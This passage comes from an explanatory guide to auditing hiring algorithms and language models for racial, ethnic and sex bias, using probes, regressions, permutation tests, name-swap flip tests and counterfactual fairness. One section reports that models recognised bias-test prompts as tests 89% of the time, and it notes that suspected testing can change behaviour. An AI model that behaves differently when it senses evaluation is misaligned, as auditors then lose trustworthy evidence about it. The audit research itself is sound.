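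Tan and colleagues concluded that languages are the main signal of ethnicity. But they always removed languages last, when nothing else was left in the section. The drop to 0.130 shows that languages are enough to reveal ethnicity, but not whether the other details would be enough without them.

In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested whether models could infer an applicant's background when every résumé listed English as the only language. They wrote 20 résumés for four professional occupations in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in all. One version had no cues about background. The other 30 combined five backgrounds (Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian and Vietnamese), three cue strengths and two wordings. The versions of each résumé were identical up to the final section. Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, read each résumé and either named a background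 or answered "cannot determine".

The nine models named the intended background, out of five, 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but their success rates ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% when the cues were faint, so a test with only explicit cues would not have distinguished them. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time, so at least one model did worse than chance on faint cues. The overall figure depends on the mix of cues Chen and Xiao wrote, and real résumés may contain fewer or fainter ones.

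Together, the experiments suggest that deleting the languages field removes one clue that is enough by itself to reveal group membership and leaves others. An employer can delete a field automatically, but clues spread through sentences about community work are harder to find. Cutting the whole section would remove those clues, along with any evidence of skill it contained.

### Recovery without a difference in scores

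Chen and Xiao also had the models score each résumé from 0 to 100 for suitability. The models could usually infer an applicant's background, but their scores for the minority and Anglo versions differed by less than 0.13 points.

This is good evidence against a large bias shared by the models, but weaker evidence that each model treats everyone equally. The figure is for an effect common to the models, so biases in opposite directions could partly cancel. Most of the models also shortlisted every applicant, as expected, since all the résumés met every mandatory requirement, so a bias that matters only for borderline applicants would not have shown up. Chen and Xiao also counted how often each background received the top score for a résumé, but the results were too uncertain to show a pattern.

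Many audits show a model two résumés and ask which is better, but the result can depend on whether the model is allowed to call a tie. When Chen and Xiao forbade ties, the ratio of minority to Anglo selection rates was 0.39, less than half the four-fifths threshold. When they allowed ties, the disparity disappeared.

Other comparisons help explain this. Chen and Xiao paired résumés that had the final section with otherwise identical ones that lacked it, in both orders. Seven of the nine models called a tie at least 94% of the time when allowed to. When forced to choose, the models mostly picked whichever résumé came first. They also favoured résumés with the section filled in, and picked a version with no ethnic cues more often (64.8%) than a version signalling any of the five backgrounds (58.8–63.4%). A forced choice can make near-indifference look like a strong preference. But an employer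 with one interview slot has to break ties somehow, so an auditor should copy the rule the employer uses.

Tan and colleagues allowed ties, so forced choices don't explain all the gaps they found. Across their 18 models, the gap in average win rate between the best- and worst-treated groups was 6.5 percentage points. Chinese and Caucasian applicants tended to do best, and Malay and Indian applicants worst. In a further test on four models, where only the languages line differed from the neutral résumé, the gap between ethnic groups was 0.8 points for one model and 13.3 for another. The two research teams used different models, countries and cues, so their results don't contradict each other, and an employer can't assume that either result applies to its own model.

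### Looking inside the model

An auditor with access to a model's workings can also train a classifier, called a probe, to predict a trait such as sex from the model's internal representation, the numbers it computes between reading an application and producing a score. A powerful probe may succeed by memorising its training examples, so *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) discusses control tasks, which a probe can solve only by memorising. If a probe does about as well on a control task as it does at predicting sex, its accuracy is weak evidence that the model's representation encodes sex.

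Even a well-controlled probe can't show that the model uses what the probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a linguistic feature about equally well from models trained on ordinary data and models trained on control data.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests this more directly by removing the information from the representation and checking whether the model's output changes. The removal may do other damage, so the auditor should also remove something at random for comparison. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) supports this comparison, since it found that with an older removal method, random removal had a bigger effect than targeted removal in two cases out of three. Two more precise methods avoided this problem. In a study of hiring, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*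 (2025), Karvonen and Marks edited the directions for race and gender inside language models, which reduced a bias that college names had triggered.

Information about a group can also affect a model's estimate of someone's competence without visibly changing its output. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) gave three small language models sentences from experts and novices, and used the average difference in internal activity between the two as a measure of perceived expertise. When users mentioned their race or gender while asking a work question, this measure often shifted, but the reading level of the answers barely changed. In a hiring task, pushing one model's activity towards "expert" raised its hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing it towards "novice" lowered the rate to 24.8%. An internal difference is therefore a reason to test more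 decisions, particularly close ones, even when the first results look equal.

### Comparing people of equal measured skill

An auditor who can see only the inputs and outputs can check whether scores still differ by group among equally skilled people. The simplest method is to sort applicants into bands by qualification and compare the groups' selection rates within each band. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting, calls equal rates within bands conditional demographic parity. The auditor should choose the bands in advance because, as *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) warns, searching every combination of attributes will make an unbiased system look biased somewhere by chance.

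With several measures of skill, a regression is more practical:

*score* = α + β × *skill* + γ*g*

Here *g* is 1 for group B and 0 for group A, and γ is the average difference in score between the groups among people with the same measured skill. Wang, Shen and Thaler applied a version of this test to 29 language models and 177 occupations in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026). They generated the candidates themselves, so they knew every qualification exactly. At equal qualifications, models that had been through the usual final stage of training selected women 13% more often than men, Black candidates 8% more often than white candidates, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

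A linear regression can miss more complicated relationships. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) presents CONDOR, a test for rankings whose formula is secret. The test uses flexible models to remove what the job-relevant features explain about both the ranking and group membership, then checks whether the two remainders are related.

All these methods need a good measure of skill, which employers rarely have. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A can do a job, and 400 of 1,000 from group B can. A perfect model advances everyone who can do the job and nobody else. The auditor can't see who is able, so they use a test that 80% of able applicants and 20% of the others pass.

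| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Able applicants who pass the test | 480 | 320 |
| Other applicants who pass the test | 80 | 120 |
| Share of those who pass whom the model advances | 86% | 73% |
| Share of those who fail whom the model advances | 27% | 14% |

Among people with the same test result, the model advances members of group A 13 percentage points more often than members of group B, even though it ignores group and makes no mistakes. The gap arises because the test is imperfect, and someone from group A who passes it is more likely to be skilled than someone from group B who passes it.

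More data makes this problem worse. Among those who pass, *z* is 5.1. With a tenth as many applicants, it would be 1.6, and the auditor would probably have dismissed the gap as chance. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) calculated how often such false findings occur. With 30,000 people, modest correlations of 0.2 and measures in which 40% of the variation was real, a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time gave them 76% of the time. When 80% of the variation was real, the rate was still 25%.

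The opposite mistake is to control for too much. In the running example, the model advances 80% of able applicants from group A and 62.5% of those from group B. If the auditor compares only able people without career breaks, the rate is 80% in both groups and the gap disappears. Controlling for the reviewers' labels also hides the gap, because the reviewers penalised the same breaks. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, suggest estimating how well each person would serve the decision maker's objective, controlling only for that estimate, and then checking how much unmeasured factors could change the result. They intend this for objectives that are clearly measurable. In hiring, an estimate based on biased labels would also be biased.

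Tests of association can also miss biases that offset each other. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* describes a bank that uses postcodes to favour white areas and then hides this by also offering loans to people with little interest in borrowing. Offers and race are no longer associated, but the bank still uses postcodes as a proxy for race. A check for something similar in Ferrara's thesis breaks each score into each feature's contribution and trains a classifier to predict the group from those contributions. A positive result still needs interpretation, because a genuine qualification that is more common in one group could also produce it.

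### Removing or shuffling a feature

If the auditor suspects a particular feature, the next step is to test the model without it. Weerts and colleagues note that in a linear model, the feature's weight shows how strongly the model uses it. In more complex models, the auditor has to change the feature and observe the output.

A common way to do this is to shuffle the feature's values among applicants, which breaks its connection with everything else about them. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the usual measure of importance:

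importance = average error after shuffling − average error before shuffling

The errors are measured against the label, so if the label is biased, a feature may count as important only because it helps reproduce the bias. An auditor interested in group differences can instead compare selection rates before and after.

Suppose the 100 able applicants with career breaks in the running example are the only people with breaks. If the auditor shuffles the breaks among all 2,000 applicants, about 20 able people in each group will have one. The model will then advance about 366 people from each group, which removes the gap and shows that the breaks caused it.

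Suppose the application shows each career break twice, as a stated break and as a gap in the employment dates. The model penalises an applicant if either field shows a break.

| | Advanced from A | Advanced from B |
|---|---|---|
| Original applications | 380 | 310 |
| One field shuffled | 366 | 300 |
| Both fields shuffled together | 366 | 366 |

Shuffling either field alone leaves nearly all of the gap, because the other field still reveals the break. An auditor who tested them one at a time might wrongly conclude that neither contributes to the gap. Shuffling related features together is safer, if the auditor can identify them.

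Shuffling also creates applicants who couldn't exist, such as someone with 20 years of experience who left school last summer. The model wasn't trained on such cases, so its scores for them may be meaningless. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) uses simulated data in which the true importance of each feature is known to show that shuffling is misleading when a flexible model is trained on correlated features. One remedy is to predict the feature from all the others and shuffle only the part they don't predict. Borgonovo and colleagues improve on this method but note that it measures only information unique to the feature. In the example, the two fields contain the same information, so each would have an importance of zero.

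Retraining the model without the feature tests whether the employer could do without it, which is a separate question from whether the existing model uses it. If the employer deletes the stated break and retrains on the same labels, the new model can learn the same penalty from the employment dates and again advance 380 and 310. Amazon's engineers faced a similar difficulty when they neutralised particular words in their recruiting tool. If the employer deletes the employment dates too and nothing else reveals the breaks, the new model can't tell the 100 applicants from other able people, and the gap closes.

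### When a feature is both a proxy and a qualification

Removal tests show that a feature affects the score, but they don't show why. Deleting a feature removes both parts of its weight: β, which reflects its link with the label within each group, and γδ, which comes from group membership. For the receptionist whose patients speak Spanish, removing the language field would make the model reveal less about national origin, but also make it worse at finding people who can do the job.

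The experiments on language models have the same ambiguity. Tan and colleagues excluded job ads that required a particular language, but a model might still treat Mandarin as useful for dealing with customers in Singapore. They acknowledge that a robotics club may suggest technical interest as well as sex. Karvonen and Marks note that a college's name may signal prestige as well as race.

An auditor therefore has to decide which features count as skill before running a conditional test. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020) describes a hypothetical employer that uses a coding test, which the job requires, and an aptitude test that gives one group an extra point. The unfair point shows up as a group difference if the auditor controls only for the coding test, but that difference disappears if the auditor controls for both tests. To decide which analysis is right, the auditor needs evidence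 about the work as well as data on scores.

An employer can't rely on accuracy to decide what text it can safely remove. Parasurama and Sedoc trained a screening model to predict which applicants recruiters had called back. They could remove enough text to lower the AUC for predicting gender to about 0.7 before the model's predictions got worse. Beyond that point, the model may have been losing information about skill or about the recruiters' preferences for men or women. It's impossible to tell which from callbacks. If the recruiters were biased, a model that predicts callbacks less accurately could predict job performance better.

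## Changing the name or stated attribute and leaving the rest alone

An auditor who has no good measure of skill can run a flip test by changing only the name or stated group on an application and submitting both versions to the model. The two versions, called a counterfactual pair, have the same qualifications, so if the model advances one and rejects the other, the qualifications can't be the reason.

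The method can also produce clearer results than selection rates. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes a team whose impact ratios showed some disparities but were too imprecise to support strong conclusions. The team then changed names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts instead.

### Field experiments with fictitious résumés

Economists developed the method to test human employers. Some earlier studies sent pairs of actors to interviews, but two actors are never quite alike, and they knew the study's purpose. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, used fictitious résumés instead. They adapted real résumés from two job sites and sorted them into stronger and weaker ones. They randomly gave half of the résumés white-sounding names, such as Emily Walsh, and the other half African-American-sounding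 names, such as Lakisha Washington. They then answered more than 1,300 newspaper ads in Boston and Chicago, usually sending two stronger and two weaker résumés to each.

Applicants with white names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while those with African-American names had to send about 15. A white name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of experience did. A stronger résumé raised callbacks by nearly 30% for applicants with white names and by less for those with African-American names.

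Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies, with four pairs going to each job. The companies contacted 24% of the applicants, and a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The most discriminating fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. On average, companies contacted men and women at about the same rate, but some favoured men and others women.

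### How to run a flip test on a model

Testing a model is much cheaper than testing employers, but most of the design choices are the same. The auditor starts with base applications and some job postings, preferably real ones. Borderline applications are the most useful, because a model that advances everyone or no one will never treat two versions of the same application differently.

The test should also include unqualified applicants. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* that a model tested only on qualified applicants could pass while promoting weak candidates from a favoured group. If the auditor writes the applications, the details in them should vary independently of one another. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), a field experiment, assigned almost every résumé trait at random, because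 when two traits always occur together it is hard to tell which one employers responded to.

Next, the auditor chooses names. Bertrand and Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth certificates to find first names that were much more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked 30 people per name, in public places in Chicago, which race they associated with it. Based on the answers, they dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively African-American in the birth records but which many people don't associate with African-Americans. Names can also suggest social class, so they compared callbacks for each name with the education of the mothers who had chosen it, and found little relationship.

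An auditor can also ask the model which group each name suggests. Without this check, a gap of zero may only mean that the model did not associate the names with the groups. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five recent language models with 40 names and acknowledge that they did not measure whether the models made this association. They repeated the analysis leaving out each name in turn, to make sure that no single name was responsible for the result.

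Another option is to state the group outright, with a line such as "Gender: Female". This makes the signal unmistakable, but few applicants write such a line, and a model may react to it differently than to a name. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on 572 real CVs. One of the models tested was JEV, a "decision model" that returns probabilities without generating text. Stating that an applicant was Asian instead of white lowered JEV's average score by 0.02 points out of 100, and using an Asian name instead of a white one lowered it by 0.11. Both effects were tiny, and only the second was statistically significant.

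The auditor then builds the pairs, and it is safer to pair two named versions with each other than to pair a named version with an unnamed original. Another decision model, Laya, gave identical answers every time Ul Haq and colleagues reran it on the same CVs. But when they added one line with a name or a stated attribute, 12% to 24% of the CVs in its top five dropped out, whichever group the line indicated. An auditor who added only Black names might have blamed race for an effect that any extra line would have had.

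Both groups also have to appear on the same applications. In one part of Vohra and Ravikiran's study, the schedule happened to put Black names on weaker applications, with an average baseline rating of 2.96 out of 5, versus 3.39 for white names. This produced an apparent penalty of 0.32 for Black names, which shrank to 0.01 when they compared names on comparable applications.

If the model sees several applications at once, the auditor should randomise their order. In Vohra and Ravikiran's ranking test, being listed first had about twice the effect of the largest demographic difference, although the data were too noisy to be sure the order effect was larger.

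Another drawback of showing near-identical applications side by side is that the model can detect the test's purpose. Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models to describe the purpose of each request in their own words. The models identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time when the applications differed only in the name, 2% of the time when they also differed in quality, and never when the request contained a single application. Field experiments face a similar risk. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* cites evidence that employers discriminate less when they suspect a test.

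Finally, the auditor submits each version more than once, since many models give different answers to the same input, and compares the decisions.

### Counting discordant pairs

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a flip test on 14 language models. They took 6,006 real postings for entry-level US jobs and generated four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one, drawn from the lists in the two field experiments. The model saw one applicant at a time, and the prompt told it to act as an HR hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen.

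The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, made the same decision about both applicants in 22,628 pairs. The other 1,396 were discordant pairs, in which the two versions received different decisions. In 953 of them only the white-named applicant advanced, and in 443 only the Black-named one did. The average gap is the difference between these counts divided by the number of pairs:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points

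McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the gap. It ignores the pairs in which both applicants got the same decision, since those don't favour either group. If names made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. In 1,396 tosses, the expected result is 698 heads, give or take about 19. The actual count of 953 is more than 13 times that far from 698. With *d*₁ and *d*₂ for the two discordant counts, the formula is

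χ² = (|*d*₁ − *d*₂| − 1)² / (*d*₁ + *d*₂)

For GPT-3.5-turbo, the statistic is 509²/1,396, or about 186. Any value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The z-test for selection rates would give about 8 on the same data, equivalent to a χ² of about 64. This is lower because the z-test treats the two groups as unrelated people and so overstates the role of chance.

The formula is unreliable for small counts, so Yashwant and colleagues use exact coin-toss probabilities when there are fewer than 25 discordant pairs. If a test finds only eight discordant pairs and seven favour group A, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the result is not significant at the 5% level.

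McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent. In Gao and colleagues' design, four pairs share each posting, and something in a posting may make a model unusually sensitive to names. In the worst case, all four pairs would always behave alike, so the effective number of pairs would be a quarter of the actual number. GPT-3.5-turbo's χ² would fall from 186 to about 46, still far above the threshold of 3.84. But Gemini-2.5-flash's, based on counts of 926 and 1,016, would fall from 4.1 to about 1, below the threshold.

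To allow for this, Gao and colleagues used a cluster bootstrap. They drew 6,006 postings at random from their list, allowing repeats, kept all four pairs for each, and recalculated the gap. They did this 2,000 times. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 95% of the results fell between 1.82 and 2.43 points. Their main findings all held after they accounted for clustering.

### The gap changes direction after 2023

A positive gap in the table means that the model favoured white-named applicants. The last column divides the number of discordant pairs by 24,024.

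| Model | Gap (points) | Only white-named advanced | Only Black-named advanced | Discordant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 | 1,099 | 1,183 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | 381 | 527 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | 404 | 571 | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 | 428 | 467 | 3.7% |
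| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | 926 | 1,016 | 8.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | 985 | 1,234 | 9.2% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 | 786 | 881 | 6.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | 543 | 792 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | 511 | 895 | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured white names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no significant gap. For two of the nine, Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, the gap is no longer significant after a correction for testing 14 models.

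Results for sex followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the 12 later models with results favoured women, by up to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku), and the other two showed no significant gap.

Gao and colleagues think the reversal is explained by changes in post-training, the stage at which developers shape a model's behaviour. That is plausible, but their comparison includes only one earlier model. They also switched off hidden reasoning where a model offered it, which employers may not do. In an exploratory test, Vohra and Ravikiran turned reasoning on for two models, and a small advantage for Black names in hiring ratings shrank from 0.075 to 0.009.

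GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is about the same size as the one Kline and colleagues found among employers, for which their main figure is 2.1 points. Gao and colleagues say the model's gap is larger, but they give Kline and colleagues' figure as 1.6 points.

The same percentage-point gap can have different practical effects. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91% of applicants, so a gap of 2.12 points means it rejected about 10% of Black-named applicants and 8% of otherwise identical white-named ones, a difference the four-fifths rule would not flag.

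### A share of tests is not a gap in points

In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) describe their 2024 study of three embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar two documents are. They added names to 554 résumés, compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the 10% of résumés most similar to each job description. The selections favored White-associated names in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%.

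In Wilson and Caliskan's study, white names were favoured in 85.1% of tests. Each test covered one model and one occupation, and checked whether the selected résumés favoured one group by a statistically significant margin. The 85.1% is therefore a share of tests and doesn't show how large the advantage was, so comparing it with Gao and colleagues' 2 points doesn't show that bias has almost disappeared.

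Suppose one model has a gap of 0.5 points in each of nine occupations. With enough résumés, every gap would be statistically significant, so the model would favour white names in 100% of tests. A second model with a gap of nine points in one occupation and none in the other eight would favour white names in only 11% of tests, although its average gap is one point, twice the first model's.

Wilson and Caliskan write that Black men's names were selected "0% of the time" compared with white men's. This means that no test showed a preference for Black men over white men, not that the models never selected a Black man.

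The designs differ too. Gao and colleagues' models assessed applicants one at a time, whereas Wilson and Caliskan's ranked résumés against each other for a limited number of places. Wilson and Caliskan also chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the US population, so name frequency may have contributed to the results. Their results are good evidence that three embedding models consistently favoured white names, but they can't be converted into a gap in points.

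### Planting a bias to check the test

A flip test may find no gap because it was too weak to detect one. An auditor can check this by adding a bias of known size to the results and seeing whether the analysis detects it.

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 pairs and gets 20 discordant ones, ten in each direction. The auditor then plants a gap of one percentage point by taking ten pairs in which both versions advanced and changing group B's decision to a rejection. The counts are now 20 and 10, χ² is 2.7, and the test does not detect the planted bias. With 20 altered pairs, the counts are 30 and 10, χ² is 9.0, and the test detects it. So this test can detect a two-point gap but could easily miss a one-point gap.

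Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50 in rankings from another part of their study, on medical triage. Their analysis recovered 0.03, 0.08, 0.19 and 0.48. These estimates are close, but the analysis could not distinguish the two smallest from zero.

One study tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In hiring, the models shortlisted Black-named applicants 0.2 points less often than white-named ones, a difference within the margin of error. None of the study's 36 planned comparisons across hiring, lending and triage was significant after correction.

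The hiring rankings were at first too imprecise to support many conclusions, so Vohra and Ravikiran added 12,000 more places. They could then rule out an average penalty for Black names of more than 0.052 of a rank, which is below the 0.067 they had chosen beforehand as the size worth ruling out. For lending and triage, they could not rule out a penalty of that size.

Planting a bias in the results tests the statistics, but not whether the model used the content of the applications. To test that, the auditor can change something in the applications that ought to matter. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three models, first confirmed that they responded to real differences in candidate quality. It then tried to provoke bias with weaker candidates, a looser prompt and language about cultural fit, but the effects of race and gender stayed very small. The open-weight model reacted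 to a few explicit signals of minority status.

### No average gap does not mean no reversals

In Gao and colleagues' results, GPT-5.4-mini gave the two applicants different decisions in 1,775 pairs, more than the 1,396 for GPT-3.5-turbo. The reversals went almost equally in both directions (871 and 904), so the average gap was only −0.14 points (χ² = 0.6), and a summary would list the model as unbiased.

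GPT-oss-120b is a more extreme case. It advanced only 13% of applicants, and about 45% of those had a counterpart with the same qualifications whom it rejected.

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) call this pattern "symmetric instability". They had language models summarise résumés under eight names, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed the applicant's fit for the job. Two of those models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, then scored the applicants.

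When the scoring models read the full résumés, some groups did consistently better than others. When they read only the fourth sentence, those differences largely disappeared, so an audit of group averages would have shown an improvement. But individual decisions became less stable. With summaries written by Gemma and a pass mark of 6 out of 10, the chance that two names on the same résumé led to different decisions rose from 5.6% to 8.8% when GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, and from 2.9% to 10.2% when Gemma did.

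Some reversals, however, come from variation between runs. Ul Haq and colleagues ran the same CVs through each model seven times and compared each run's top five with the top five by average score. About 30% of places differed for GPT-6 Luna, 18% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 3% for JEV. Adding a name or a stated attribute removed between 4% and 15% of GPT-6.1 Sol's original top five, so it changed the shortlist less than running the model again did.

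Random variation of this kind doesn't favour either group, but it can hide a real gap. In the example with the planted bias, counts of 30 and 10 gave a χ² of 9.0. If random variation adds 100 reversals in each direction, the counts become 130 and 110. The gap is still two points, but χ² falls to 1.5.

To find out how many reversals are due to group membership, the auditor needs two further comparisons. Rerunning the same application with the same name measures random variation. Swapping the name for another from the same group measures both random variation and any sensitivity to the wording. Only a reversal rate above that of the same-group swaps is evidence that the group matters.

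Gao and colleagues reported neither comparison. They set each model's temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness, and treated its answers as fixed. But Vohra and Ravikiran note that answers can still vary at that setting, so it is unclear how many of GPT-5.4-mini's 1,775 reversals were due to race.

Nghiem and colleagues made both comparisons for the wording of the fourth sentence. In 72–88% of the cases where changing the name made a large difference, rerunning the model with the same name did too. Two names from different racial groups were still more likely to produce a large difference than two names from the same group. Name changes seem mainly to affect decisions that were already unstable, so an employer could find many of these decisions by running each application twice, without knowing anyone's group.

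### Flip tests on applicant-tracking systems

Many employers use applicant-tracking systems that rank candidates by how closely their résumés match a job description. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, designed a flip test for such systems and demonstrated it on artificial résumés. They took 100 candidates for each of five jobs, made nine altered versions of each résumé, and treated the top ten candidates for each job as the shortlist. Between 1.6% and 3.2% of candidates moved on or off the shortlist, depending on the version, and anything up to 5% passes the test.

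That rate looks low partly because 90% of the candidates were never on the shortlist. Of those who were, between 8% and 16% lost their place.

A more serious problem is that, in this design, all 100 candidates for a job get the same alteration and are ranked only against each other. Ten people always make the shortlist, so the number who lose a place always equals the number who gain one, and McNemar's test can never find a difference. If a system took ten points off every woman's score, the ranking of 100 women would stay the same. Comparing scores would reveal the penalty, and when Yashwant and colleagues did this, they found only very small differences. Ul Haq and colleagues avoided the problem by ranking each altered CV among the unaltered ones.

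Each of the nine versions also changed at least two attributes. The version that moved candidates furthest in the ranking changed sex, age and disability together, so the test can't show which of them mattered.

An auditor can also apply a flip test to decisions that a system has already made. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) replaces each person's protected attributes and known proxies with those of the most favoured group, scores the person again and flags the decision if it changes. In a test on census data, with a high income standing in for being hired, reviewing the 5% of decisions the method ranked most suspect identified 55% of the harmed people, compared with 6% when choosing cases by group membership. But the method can only detect proxies the auditor has listed.

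In the running example, the model's inputs include neither names nor a group field. If the auditor swaps the names on all 2,000 applications, every score stays the same, so there are no discordant pairs. Testing the analysis on a planted bias would confirm that it works, which would make the result look even more reassuring. But the model would still reject 90 of the 100 able applicants with career breaks.

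## Deciding what else must change with the attribute

Swapping names tests only one way that group membership can affect an application. In the running example, all 100 able applicants with career breaks belong to group B. If they had belonged to group A, they would have had different names, and some might have had different careers. An auditor has to decide which other details to change along with the attribute, and that choice determines what the test measures.

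### Paths from group to score

A causal graph makes the choices explicit. It has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. In a simple graph of hiring, demographic group can affect the score along four paths. One runs directly from group to score and represents the model's use of a name or a stated group. The other three pass through schooling, career breaks, and affiliations such as clubs and alumni networks.

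The direct effect is the part of group's effect on the score that doesn't pass through schooling, breaks or affiliations, and the indirect effect is the part that does. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) explains two versions of the direct effect using a 1970s study of graduate admissions at Berkeley. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments. It arose overall because women applied more often to competitive departments. The controlled direct effect of sex is the difference in admissions between listing every applicant as male and listing every applicant as female, if everyone applied to the same department, such as maths. The natural direct effect is the same difference if applicants kept the departments they would have chosen anyway.

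In symbols, let *Y*(*g*, *m*) be the share of applicants who would advance if their applications showed group *g* and intermediate features *m*. Let *m*_A and *m*_B be the features the same people would have as members of A and of B. Then

direct effect = *Y*(B, *m*_A) − *Y*(A, *m*_A)

indirect effect = *Y*(A, *m*_B) − *Y*(A, *m*_A)

In the running example, suppose that able applicants in A would have had career breaks as often as able applicants in B if they had belonged to B. The direct effect is 80% − 80% = 0. The indirect effect is 62.5% − 80%, or −17.5 percentage points.

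The direct effect can also depend on the values at which the auditor holds the other features. Suppose a different model does receive names. It advances 80% of able applicants without a break, whatever their name. Among able applicants with a break, it advances 40% of those with group A names and 10% of those with group B names. A flip test would find a gap of 30 percentage points on applications with breaks and no gap on those without. Auditors should therefore swap names on applications with a range of histories, including those they suspect the model treats badly.

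### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a standard that covers all the paths at once. A decision is counterfactually fair to someone if it would have been the same had they belonged to another group, allowing for everything else about them that would then have been different. The formula is

P(*Ŷ*(*g*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *G* = *g*) = P(*Ŷ*(*g*′) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *G* = *g*)

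Here *G* is the person's actual group, *X* is the rest of their recorded features, and *Ŷ*(*g*′) is the decision they would have received as a member of group *g*′. The two sides must be equal for every possible decision *y* and every group *g*′. Only the background factors that group membership does not affect stay fixed.

Suppose that belonging to group B reduces each member's work experience by two years, and an applicant from B has eight years of experience. The auditor infers the applicant's background factors from the application. In group A, those same factors would have produced ten years of experience. The auditor then switches the group to A, changes the experience to ten years and reruns the screening model, which fails the test if the score rises.

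Under these assumptions, any model that rewards experience and ignores group will fail. Kusner and colleagues give an example from car insurance in which aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do drivers of a particular race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars but ignores race will overcharge that group. In a linear model, the insurer can correct this by including race in the regression, so leaving race out makes the prices less fair.

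They also tried the method on survey data covering 21,790 law students, predicting first-year grades from college grades, entrance-exam scores, race and sex. In one version, they estimated the part of each score that race and sex could predict and used only the remainder. The typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 using all the information and 0.894 leaving out only race and sex. It is hard to know how much that loss of accuracy matters, because Kusner and colleagues believe that the first-year grades are biased too.

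In general, a model is guaranteed to meet counterfactual fairness only if it uses information that group membership does not affect, and Kusner and colleagues accept that many problems have little such information. Even a perfect prediction can fail the standard. In their loan example, prejudiced employers make some people more likely to default, so a lender that predicts defaults correctly is still not counterfactually fair. By the same reasoning, a screening model that measured ability perfectly would fail if one group had had fewer chances to acquire that ability. Counterfactual fairness is meant to stop earlier disadvantages from affecting decisions, which is different from testing whether a model measures skill.

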